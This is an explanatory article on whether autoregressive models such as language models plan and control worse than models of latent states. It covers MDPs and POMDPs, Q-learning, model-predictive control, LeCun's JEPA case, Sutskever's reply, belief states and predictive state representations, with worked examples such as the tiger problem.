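# Predicting observations versus modelling latent states: are autoregressive models limited in planning and control?

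## Background: observations, states and learning to act

Autoregressive models learn to predict each element of a sequence from the elements before it. The best known are large language models, which underlie chatbots and coding agents and predict tokens (words or pieces of words). Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot running one) learns to act so as to collect reward. Many of its methods predict the condition of the agent's surroundings and how an action will change it. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained to predict what comes next in its data can plan and control well. The debate uses terms from both control theory and language modelling.

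### Deciding with part of the facts

A whist player is deciding whether to lead the king of hearts. Leaving trumps aside, the highest heart takes the trick, so the king is sure to win if the ace has already been played, but may well lose if an opponent still holds it. The table looks the same in both cases because the finished tricks lie face down, so the player has to remember whether the ace was played in an earlier trick. If it has not been played, the player cannot tell from memory who holds it and can only judge the odds from how the others have played.

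Problems of this shape go by the name of sequential decision-making: an agent acts, its environment changes, the agent sees something of the change and acts again. The usual formal description starts from an easier case, in which nothing is hidden. This is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define by four ingredients:

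- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier states would not change them. A state therefore has to contain everything that affects what happens next, whether or not anyone can observe it. In chess, that means the position on the board plus a few facts the board does not show, such as whether the king has already moved.

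In whist, the state includes the other players' hands, which the agent cannot see. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, handles such cases by adding a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent receives observation o when action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in a large office building. Its wheels sometimes overshoot, its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction, and many corridors look alike. If the robot chose each action from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looked the same. A POMDP also treats acting on the world and gathering information as parts of the same decision problem. Stopping to read a sign takes time but shows the robot where it is, and the same calculation weighs both effects.

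What the robot can use is its history, meaning everything it has observed and done up to the present step:

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it maps a history to an action or to probabilities over actions. If the agent observes the state and knows how the environment works, the policy needs only the current state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that if the agent does not know how the environment works, the history is useful even when the state is fully observed, because the agent can learn from past transitions what its actions do.

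Histories grow without limit, so practical agents shorten them. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the common ways to do this. The crudest is to treat the last few observations as the state, which loses anything older. Another is to have a recurrent neural network, described below, maintain a running summary. The classical solution is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over possible states. The agent updates this distribution with each observation.

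To compare policies one needs a measure of how well they do in the long run. The value of a state under a given policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, which keeps the total finite and favours quicker routes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away 0.84. Value obeys a recursive equation. For a policy π that picks action π(s) in state s,

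V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands. Richard Bellman's optimality equation of 1957 has the same form, with the best available action in place of the one the policy picks. If the agent knows T and R and the states are few enough to list, it can solve these equations directly.

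### Learning to act, with and without a model

Reinforcement learning addresses the usual case, in which the agent does not know T and R. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes the field's two main kinds of method. Model-based methods estimate the decision process from experience and use the estimate to decide how to act, while model-free methods learn values or a policy without estimating the process.

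Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the textbook model-free method. It works with a quantity Q(s, a): the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. In the tabular version the agent keeps one number for every pair of state and action. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it corrects one entry:

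Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression in the large brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old entry. The learning rate η sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the old entry.

A small example from *Reinforcement Learning* shows how the Q-values change. Five cells stand in a column. The top and bottom cells end the episode, and only entering the bottom one earns a reward, which is 1. The three cells in between are s₁, s₂ and s₃, from the top down. The discount γ is 0.9, and η is 1, so each new estimate replaces the old. The table starts at zero. In the first episode the agent wanders until it steps down from s₃ into the goal, and Q(s₃, down) becomes 1. In the second it steps from s₂ to s₃, and Q(s₂,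 down) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third it steps from s₁ to s₂, and Q(s₁, down) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Information about the reward moves back one cell per episode, and the table never contains a prediction of which cell follows which.

The agent has to try actions that currently look poor, or it may never find better ones. Agents commonly take a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and η shrinks at a suitable rate, the table provably converges to the right values. Larger problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates Q instead. The deep Q-network of 2015 learned to play a range of Atari video games this way from screen images, some of them better than people do.

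Model-free methods may need many interactions with the environment, which is much less tolerable with a physical robot than in a video game. A model-based agent uses its interactions to learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. It can then repeatedly feed the model its own predictions to produce a rollout, which is a stretch of imagined experience. Some agents train a policy on rollouts. Others use rollouts to choose each action when they need to act, which is called planning.

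Model-predictive control is the standard form of planning on the spot. At every step the agent looks for the sequence of actions, over a fixed number of steps ahead, that maximises the expected sum

R(sₜ, aₜ) + R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + R(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) + V(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁)

in which the world model supplies the future states and the last term is an estimate of everything beyond the horizon. The agent carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again from there. The search itself can be simple. One method draws many random action sequences, scores a rollout of each and keeps the best; a refinement, the cross-entropy method, draws the next batch from around the best few and repeats. In the column of cells, an agent that already had a correct model could stand in s₁, roll out "down, down, down", and find a reward of 1 two steps after the first move, worth 0.9² = 0.81. That is the figure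 Q-learning reached after three episodes. Of course, the agent would first have had to get the model from somewhere.

In this basic form the plan is a fixed list of actions, which can earn less reward when outcomes depend on chance. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a two-step example. Going down first earns 20 for certain. Going up first leads, with equal odds, to one of two places. In one, going up again earns 30 and going down earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are reversed. Any fixed list that begins with "up" earns 15 on average, so the planner goes down and collects 20. An agent that planned to choose its second action after seeing where it had landed would go up first and collect 30 every time. Replanning after each step often reduces this problem, but it doesn't help here because the planner has already gone down by the time it replans.

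Much of this apparatus comes from control theory, the engineering of systems that steer other systems. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they minimise costs where reinforcement learning maximises rewards. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the Markov decision process as a central concept in both fields. Zhu sorts the classical tools by what the engineer knows. In a linear plant, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, plus noise: sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + noise. If the engineer knows the matrices A and B and can observe the state directly, and the costs are quadratic, the linear quadratic regulator gives the best action as a fixed formula of the state. If the sensors show the state only partly and noisily, the Kalman filter estimates it from the history. When the noise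 is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, using this estimate in the regulator in place of the true state is provably optimal. If A and B are unknown, system identification fits them to recorded trajectories. In control theory, the designer often chooses the state variables in advance, such as positions and velocities.

The idea of an agent with an internal model of the world also comes from psychology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold working models of their surroundings and test actions on those models. The paper then follows the idea to Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990), which combined acting, model learning and planning in a single loop.

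### Predicting sequences

Language modelling began from a different task. There is a body of text, and the aim is to say how probable any given sequence of words is. Nobody specifies a state, and the model has no actions to choose. The starting point is an identity of probability theory, the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

or, more briefly, the product over t of P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This is the autoregressive factorisation. It holds exactly for every probability distribution over sequences, so a model that got every next-element probability right would have the probability of every whole sequence right as well. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Working with Sequences* illustrates it with three words. If a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05, "cat" after "the" 0.01, and "sat" after "the cat" 0.2, then "the cat sat" has probability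 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand.

Training turns the product into a sum by taking logarithms. The next-token loss of a sequence is

L = − ( log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) )

where p stands for the model's probabilities. In the example the three terms come to about 3.0, 4.6 and 1.6 (in natural logarithms), 9.2 in all. Training adjusts the network's weights, over and over, to bring this number down across the whole body of text. No one has to label anything, because each token serves as the answer to the question posed by the tokens before it. To generate text, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, appends it and continues from the longer sequence. That too is a rollout, made of tokens.

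The past keeps getting longer, which makes it difficult to use in full in practice. The earliest language models used only the most recent part. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the last one, two or three words, using counts of what followed them in the data. This is a Markov assumption that treats the last few words as the state. A recurrent neural network instead keeps a fixed-size vector, m, updates it with each token by a learned function, mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁, xₜ), and predicts the next token from it. The vector takes up as much memory after ten thousand tokens as after ten, so the network has to compress the past and cannot recover information that the update drops.

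The transformer, the architecture behind most current large language models, stores information about each past token and retrieves it when processing later ones. Each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a content vector. (The literature calls the content vector a "value", which is unrelated to value in reinforcement learning.) For the newest token, the layer compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the content vectors. This operation is called attention. It lets the model directly use a name from three hundred tokens back when processing a pronoun. Any earlier key may be used for a later token, so the model stores them all, and the store grows with every token up to the limit of the context window, the longest sequence the model can take in. Transformers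 and recurrent networks differ in how they store information about the past, but both are autoregressive and can be trained on the same loss.

Developers first pretrain a current language model to predict the next token of internet-scale text, using the loss above, and then, as Zhu describes, fine-tune it and train it further by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and produce a long chain of thought before they answer. In the terms of the decision process, the text so far is the history, the next token is the action, the network is the policy, and the reward might be a point for a correct final answer.

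The two vocabularies overlap most when a language model works as an agent, for example by issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. The transcript is then a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. Zhu points out that when the probability of this sequence is factorised, the factors for the action tokens, P(aₜ | hₜ), make up a policy, and the factors for the observation tokens, P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), make up a world model that predicts observations. A network trained on every token of such transcripts learns an estimate of both.

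## The thesis and the premises it rests on

The thesis is that, given similar data and computing power, an agent whose model learned to predict observations will plan and control worse than one whose model learned how actions change a latent state. Its best-known proponent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He now chairs AMI Labs, which builds the kind of world model he recommends. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, gives the reported size of its first funding round as $1 billion. LeCun therefore has a financial interest in the answer, although he published the argument years before he founded the company.

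### LeCun's case

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could learn to reason and plan. He proposed a design for a whole agent, which Dawid and LeCun (2023) summarise in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. A perception module estimates the present state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. Part of the cost is fixed and stands for basic needs such as avoiding pain. The rest comes from a trained critic, which predicts future cost much as a value function predicts future reward. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost, and can improve its plan without trying any actions out. Dawid and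 LeCun liken this cycle to model-predictive control with a learned model.

In LeCun's view, autoregressive models fall short of the design partly because they predict too much. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why this is a bigger problem for video than for text. A language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. LeCun argues that nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over all possible video frames, and that a model that has to predict pixels therefore uses its resources on details that its input does not determine. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports LeCun's example of a pen balanced on a hand. We can predict that the pen will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction.

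His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder network turns each observation into a vector, and a predictor network predicts the vector of the next observation without producing the observation itself. The encoder can therefore leave out unpredictable details. Training has to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every observation the same vector and prediction becomes trivial.

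The claim about distributions is weaker than it sounds. A model that cuts a frame into tokens and predicts them one at a time defines a probability for every possible frame by the chain rule, just as a language model does for every possible page. LeCun knows of such models but replies that they don't work that well, which is a claim about performance that experiments can test.

LeCun also objects that a pure language model does not search. It produces an answer token by token and never compares candidate answers against a goal. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and use a second network to pick the best. But he regards this as primitive search, and says such systems are no longer pure language models. He would rather search in a continuous representation space than among strings of tokens.

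A further objection concerns errors. In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The slides conclude that autoregressive language models are "doomed" without a major redesign.

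LeCun often adds an argument about quantities of data. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, he estimates that a language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He compares this with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the optic nerves, or 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. He repeated the comparison in an interview covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), and concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, an autoregressive model could train on video too, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer modelling latent states to predicting observations.

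### What LeCun concedes

LeCun's list of things that language models do badly has become shorter. In a Harvard lecture in March 2024, he conceded that they help with writing code but put "reasoning, planning, math" among the things they are not good for (LeCun, 2024). In the Brown lecture in April 2026, he asked why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear a dinner table.

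LeCun went further in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him as saying that next-word prediction excels at tasks with predictable sequences, such as coding and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. This is the reporter's paraphrase, but others who covered the event wrote much the same. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his remark that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

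The concession is hard to reconcile with the error formula. Proofs and programs are long, and one wrong step can ruin them, so if (1 − e)ⁿ holds, autoregressive models should fail at them most often.

It is also unclear whether predictability explains language models' success in code and mathematics. A new proof is hardly predictable in the everyday sense. The two fields share another feature, which LeCun mentions in the conversation with Manyika: a computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers can reward a model for correct ones without asking a person. If automatic checking explains the success, language models should struggle wherever trials are slow and costly, as with robots, whether or not the scene is full of unpredictable detail, and the remedy would differ from one aimed at unpredictability.

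LeCun applies the thesis to software agents as well as robots. Nam quotes him as saying in Seoul that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. To the extent that coding agents act well in the digital world, either a language model can predict consequences or acting well there takes less prediction than he supposes.

### A formal version

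Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, put the thesis into symbols. A language model, they write, uses the next-token loss to learn P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), and everything in that expression belongs to the observation space X. A world model learns a transition function in a state space S:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

As in a POMDP, each state gives rise to an observation, xₜ ~ P(xₜ | sₜ), with some loss of information. The authors use the example "He dropped the glass, and it shattered." The underlying sequence is a state in which someone holds an intact glass, an action (letting go) and a new state in which the glass lies broken on the floor. The sentence leaves out the height of the fall and the hardness of the floor. Many different states could have produced the same words, so the authors doubt that more text alone would always reveal the real one.

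They call the difference between the two formulas an "objective-level mismatch" and derive three design principles from it:

- decode observations into explicit latent states before reasoning about them;
- update the state with a transition function, instead of letting a conversation pile up in the context;
- plan in state space, not in observation space.

They qualify their claims extensively, describing the principles as hypotheses, not established requirements for intelligence. They accept that researchers have found representations of objects, spatial relations and simple physics inside language models, and argue only that the training objective doesn't force these representations to be consistent or to change correctly when the world does. They also grant that some domains may have no well-defined state space. They present their one experiment, on a small game called FLUX, as an illustration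 that cannot establish a general gap.

The caveats leave two problems. First, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) gives the form of a model but, unlike the next-token loss, doesn't specify a training objective. Since the states aren't observed directly, the signal for training f has to come from observations, rewards or the model's own latent vectors. Second, the loss of information affects both kinds of model equally, because a world model has to infer its state from the same observations that a language model receives. If a fact about the glass never shows up in the history, neither model can recover it.

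### The case for predicting observations

The best-known version of the opposing view comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that predicting the next token well enough requires a model to understand what produced it.

Suppose a model is trained on written records of whist games to predict each next card. Once a player has failed to follow a lead in hearts, that player has none left and cannot play one for the rest of the deal. A model that doesn't use this information will keep giving hearts some probability on that player's turns, which raises its loss. Expected loss is lowest only when the model predicts the true probabilities, which depend on everything in the history that bears on the next card. Training on prediction therefore favours keeping track of the hidden cards, even if the model is never told what a hand is.

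Sutskever's argument depends heavily on the words "well enough". It is strongest for a perfect predictor, while the thesis is about the imperfect ones that people can build. If knowing some fact lowers the loss by 1 on one token in ten thousand, it lowers the average loss per token by 0.0001. A model may never learn the fact in training for so small a gain, yet a plan may depend on it.

### Four questions behind one phrase

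"Observation space versus latent state" sounds like a single choice, but it runs together four questions about a system:

- What does the training loss compare?
- What does the network represent inside?
- What does the system roll forward when it imagines the future?
- Does it search among possible actions before it acts?

The table gives the answers for six systems. The language model is pretrained and generates text in the ordinary way. Decision Transformer (2021) receives a target for total reward and outputs actions meant to achieve it. IRIS and Dreamer learn to act inside their own world models, and both have learned Atari games this way. MuZero is DeepMind's program for board games and Atari. The joint-embedding model, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), is a JEPA that learns from pixels.

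| System | What the loss compares | What the network holds inside | What it rolls forward | Search before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Predicted and actual next token | Vectors for each token in the context; no set state | Tokens | None |
| Decision Transformer | Predicted and recorded action | Vectors for recent observations, actions and reward targets | Nothing | None |
| IRIS | Rebuilt and actual frame; predicted and actual frame tokens, reward and end of episode | Vectors for recent frame tokens and actions | Frame tokens | None; a policy learns from rollouts |
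| Dreamer (versions 1–3) | Rebuilt and actual observation; predicted and actual reward; predicted and inferred latent state | A recurrent vector and a sampled code, which together serve as the state | Latent states | None; a policy learns from rollouts |
| MuZero | Predicted reward, value and move probabilities, and their targets from play and search | A latent state that need not allow anyone to rebuild the observation | Latent states | Tree search at each move |
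| LeWorldModel | Predicted and encoded next latent state, plus a term against collapse | A latent vector for each frame | Latent states | Search over action sequences |

The answers can vary independently. Dreamer's loss includes reconstructing observations, but its rollouts consist of latent states. IRIS is a world model by any usual definition, yet it predicts with an autoregressive transformer and its rollouts consist of tokenized observations. Autoregression doesn't separate the two approaches either. LeCun describes the world model in his own planner as "applied auto-regressively in representation space", which means that it also takes its own predictions as input.

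The column on internal representations is the least informative because it can list only the structures that hold information, such as a language model's vectors, and not what they encode. Finding out whether those vectors encode the state of a card game requires looking inside a trained model.

The holders of the thesis recommend different things. LeCun wants latent states in both the loss and the rollouts, and he wants search. He tells researchers to abandon generative models, which would rule out Dreamer's reconstruction as well as language models. He also tells them to switch from reinforcement learning to model-predictive control, using reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. Alaswad and colleagues trace the fault to the loss, but their three principles cover only representation, rollouts and search. They later suggest new losses that would reward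 consistent states.

The language-model row also describes fewer and fewer of the systems in use, because more of them are now trained with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. These models are still autoregressive, so their successes count against the claim that autoregressive models cannot plan, but they are weaker evidence of what next-token prediction achieves alone.

### The argument in five premises

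The case for the thesis has five premises, but it does not need all of them. If planning needs an explicit model of states and predicting observations does not provide one, autoregressive models are already seriously limited. Wasted capacity and growing errors would be separate reasons to expect worse performance. But because the thesis is a comparison, a fault supports it only if that fault affects models of latent states less.

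1. Predicting observations does not secure a state. A model can reach a low loss while its internal vectors lack facts that the right action depends on. Read modestly, this means only that training gives no guarantee. A proof that any sufficiently good predictor must carry a belief state would refute it, provided that real models are good enough for the proof to apply. The bolder reading is that trained sequence models generally have no usable state. Experiments would refute that by finding the state inside such models and showing that their outputs depend on it.

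2. Predicting observations wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. LeCun presses this point for video and sensor data and largely exempts text. It would be false if agents that predict frames controlled as well as agents that predict latent states, with equal data and computation, even in scenes full of irrelevant movement. It would also lose force if latent prediction tended to discard small things that matter, such as a ball a few pixels wide.

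3. Errors compound when a model predicts observations. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no way back from a mistake, so a model that notices and corrects its slips escapes it. Latent rollouts accumulate errors too, which means that the premise has to be about speed: errors must grow faster in observations than in latent states. A fair comparison that found equal growth would refute it. Alaswad and colleagues put their trust in feedback from the environment, which lets a world model correct its state, but a language-model agent also reads the result of one command before it issues the next.

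4. Predicting observations confuses seeing with doing. From records of other people's behaviour a model learns what tends to accompany an action, P(Y | X). What the action would bring about, written P(Y | do(X)), can be different: people carrying umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but handing out umbrellas will not cause any. Alaswad and colleagues admit that a world model trained only on passive records can make the same mistake, and they also think that language reliably encodes causal relationships. The premise fails if sequence models predict the results of their own actions as well as latent-state models do when both learn from the same data. The fault would then lie in the data.

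5. Planning needs an explicit model, meaning a world model that forms a separate component, which a search procedure can query about actions nobody has taken yet. An agent without such a component would refute this if it solved planning problems as well as agents that have one. The problems would have to be unfamiliar, since a policy can simply have learned good actions for familiar ones. A language model that writes out several options in its chain of thought, follows up each and drops the bad ones is harder to classify. If it plans well, it is evidence against the need for a separate component, but it may still be planning by predicting consequences.

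## Must a good predictor of observations track the state?

A perfect predictor of observations must track the state, except for facts that never affect an observation. Premise 1, that predicting observations does not guarantee a model of the state, can therefore hold only for imperfect predictors, or for perfect ones that store the state in a form a planner cannot easily use.

### The tiger problem

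Kaelbling and colleagues explain belief states with an agent that faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1. It then hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time and from the wrong side 15% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

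The state is the tiger's position, and the belief state is a probability for each position. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over all the old states s gives the probability of each new state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Listening does not move the tiger, so only O changes the belief here. One growl from the left raises the belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, whereas a second growl from the right would return it to 0.5.

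| Lead of left growls over right growls | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door | Correct probability that the next growl comes from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | 0.846 |

The tiger's most likely position is the same after one growl as after two from the same side, but the best action is different, so the agent needs the probability and not just its best guess. An agent that plays indefinitely should listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If its hearing were only 65% reliable, it would need to hear five more.

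Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief state as a sufficient statistic for the history. Once the agent has it, nothing else in the history would improve its estimate of the state or raise its expected reward. In this game the lead is a sufficient statistic too, so an agent can play perfectly by counting growls, without calculating a probability.

Now take a model that only predicts growls. Its training data are records of what the agent did and heard, with no rewards and no mention of where the tiger was. If b is the belief that the tiger is on the left, the correct probability that the next growl comes from the left is

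p = 0.85 b + 0.15 (1 − b) = 0.15 + 0.7 b

Different beliefs give different values of p, so one can invert the formula to get b = (p − 0.15) / 0.7. A model that outputs 0.745 after one growl and 0.829 after two has in effect computed the belief, however it works internally.

### From the next observation to the whole future

The tiger problem is unusually easy because one number describes the belief. If there were a hundred possible states, a single growl probability could not reveal a belief made up of a hundred numbers. The general argument therefore also uses the model's predictions for longer histories. By the chain rule, the probability of the next two observations after history h, if the agent takes actions a₁ and a₂, is

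P(o₁, o₂ | h, a₁, a₂) = P(o₁ | h, a₁) × P(o₂ | h, a₁, o₁, a₂)

and so on for any number of steps. A model that gets every factor right, for every history, fixes the probability of every sequence of observations under every sequence of actions. If two histories lead to different futures, the model has to give them different predictions somewhere along the way, and it can do so only if it still has access to the difference between them. So it must have the information in a belief state in the broad sense, a summary that predicts the future as well as the whole history does.

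Information about the state is valuable for control. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result that an agent that has the exact belief state and knows the transition, observation and reward models can compute both the probabilities of future observations and the best achievable values.

### States made of predictions

A model can go further and do without hidden states altogether. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) defines a test as a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of such predictions from which one can calculate the prediction for every other test. Like a belief state, it is a sufficient statistic, but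 it refers only to actions and observations.

In the float/reset example, a counter sits on a row of five squares. The "float" action moves it one square left or right at random (at either end, it may stay where it is), and the "reset" action sends it to the rightmost square. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the counter is already on the rightmost square, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. If the agent floats once or twice after a reset, the probability that the next reset produces a 1 is 0.5. After three or four floats it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats.

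An agent that sees only a fixed window of recent steps can't predict this system exactly, because a long run of floats fills the window and the agent loses count. A POMDP agent would keep a probability for each of the five squares. Littman and colleagues show that two predictions are enough: the probability of a 1 if the agent resets now, and the probability of a 1 if it floats once and then resets. The pair starts at (1, 0.5) and moves with each float to (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.375) and so on. No pair occurs twice, so each one identifies how many floats there have been.

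The update from one pair to the next is nonlinear in this example. For linear representations, the paper proves that any system a POMDP with n states can describe can also be described by at most n predictions. A test has some probability of being passed from each of the n hidden states, and the prediction for the test is the average of these n probabilities, weighted by the belief. At most n such lists of probabilities can be linearly independent, so the predictions for at most n well-chosen tests determine the predictions for all the others. To update the prediction for a test t after action a and observation o, the agent divides the old prediction for "a, o, then t" by the old prediction for "a, o".

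Predictive state representations are the most serious challenge to the contrast that Alaswad and colleagues draw between an observation space X and a state space S. Such a representation has a state and a rule for how actions change it, but every number in that state is the probability of an observation. In principle, then, predicting observations and modelling states can be the same thing.

The predictions in this representation are still broader than those scored in next-token training. A test can run for many steps and include any sequence of actions, while the next-token loss scores one step at a time, after whatever actions are in the data. Littman and colleagues proved that a small set of predictions exists, but they left open how well agents could learn such representations.

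### Where the guarantee fails

Some facts affect reward but no later observation. Suppose a sorting robot sees a red or blue stamp on a box, turns the box over, and then has to put it in the left or right bin. Which bin earns the reward depends on the stamp's colour, but the rest of the video looks the same either way, so a model that no longer stores the colour can still predict every later frame perfectly. Kim notes more generally that a state can be good enough for predicting observations but not for choosing actions. The remedy is to have the model predict rewards too, which an autoregressive model can do as easily as any other.

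The guarantee also requires correct predictions for every history, and training data contain only some histories. Suppose the records of the tiger game all come from expert players, who open a door as soon as one side has a lead of two, so a lead of three never occurs. The right prediction after three growls from the left is 0.846, but a model could output 0.5 there without increasing its training loss. It might still generalise correctly, especially if it has learned something like a count. A model with latent states trained on the same records would have the same problem.

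The weak point in Sutskever's argument is that remembering a fact may barely reduce the loss, even when the data do cover that fact. If a robot has to remember the colour of a lamp for 1,000 steps to predict which way an exit sign will point, remembering it reduces the loss by one bit at the sign, or 0.001 bits per step when averaged over the 1,000 steps.

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) shows how general this is for hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions. With n hidden states, a predictor that sees only roughly the last (log n)/ε observations comes, on average, within ε of the best predictor that knows the whole past. This works because the past carries at most log n bits of information about the future, so ignoring its older parts cannot raise the loss by more than ε per step for very long. With two hidden states and ε = 0.001 bits, the window is about 1,000 observations.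 Low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the state. But the paper also proves that some hidden Markov models require a window of this length, so lowering the loss further eventually forces a model to use older information.

A decisive fact can have a small effect on the loss even when it is recent and common. In the tiger game, a predictor that treats a lead of two as a lead of one gives the next growl a probability of 0.745 instead of 0.829, which raises its loss at that step by only 0.03 bits on average. An agent that took its belief from this predictor would value the safe door at −6.5 instead of +6.7, and would keep listening despite the penalty for doing so. Training on reward can correct such errors because it weights a mistake by how much reward the agent loses. Latent prediction does not have this advantage by itself, because forgetting a fact that barely affects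 later latent states barely changes the latent loss.

Other facts follow from the history but are too hard to work out. A document might print the product of two 300-digit primes and, a few lines later, the primes themselves. The product determines both primes, so a perfect predictor would get them right, but no published method finds them in a reasonable time. A latent-state model would also have to factor the number.

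A fact can also be easy to compute but hard to learn. Suppose each line of a log gives the positions of a hundred switches and then records whether a lamp is lit, which happens when an odd number of switches are on. A short program can compute this function, called parity. But Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Belief State Transformer* that gradient-based training is known to be bad at learning parity, and that researchers have conjectured that it needs exponentially many examples. The positions of any ninety-nine switches reveal nothing about the lamp without the hundredth, so learning part of the rule does not reduce a network's loss.

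### A perfect predictor without a belief state in any one vector

Hu and colleagues define a belief state as a single vector, computed from the sequence so far, from which some function can sample all the remaining tokens. Their main result on next-token prediction concerns where a model stores its information. They prove that a model can predict every next token perfectly even when the vector it predicts from is not a belief state.

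The proof uses two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so the model can compute the same vector for A as for B at the first position and still predict C with certainty. At the next step, it can use the first letter to predict the correct ending. Its loss is then as low as possible, one bit for the first letter and zero for the rest. Yet the vector at the first position contains no information about whether the sequence will end in A or B.

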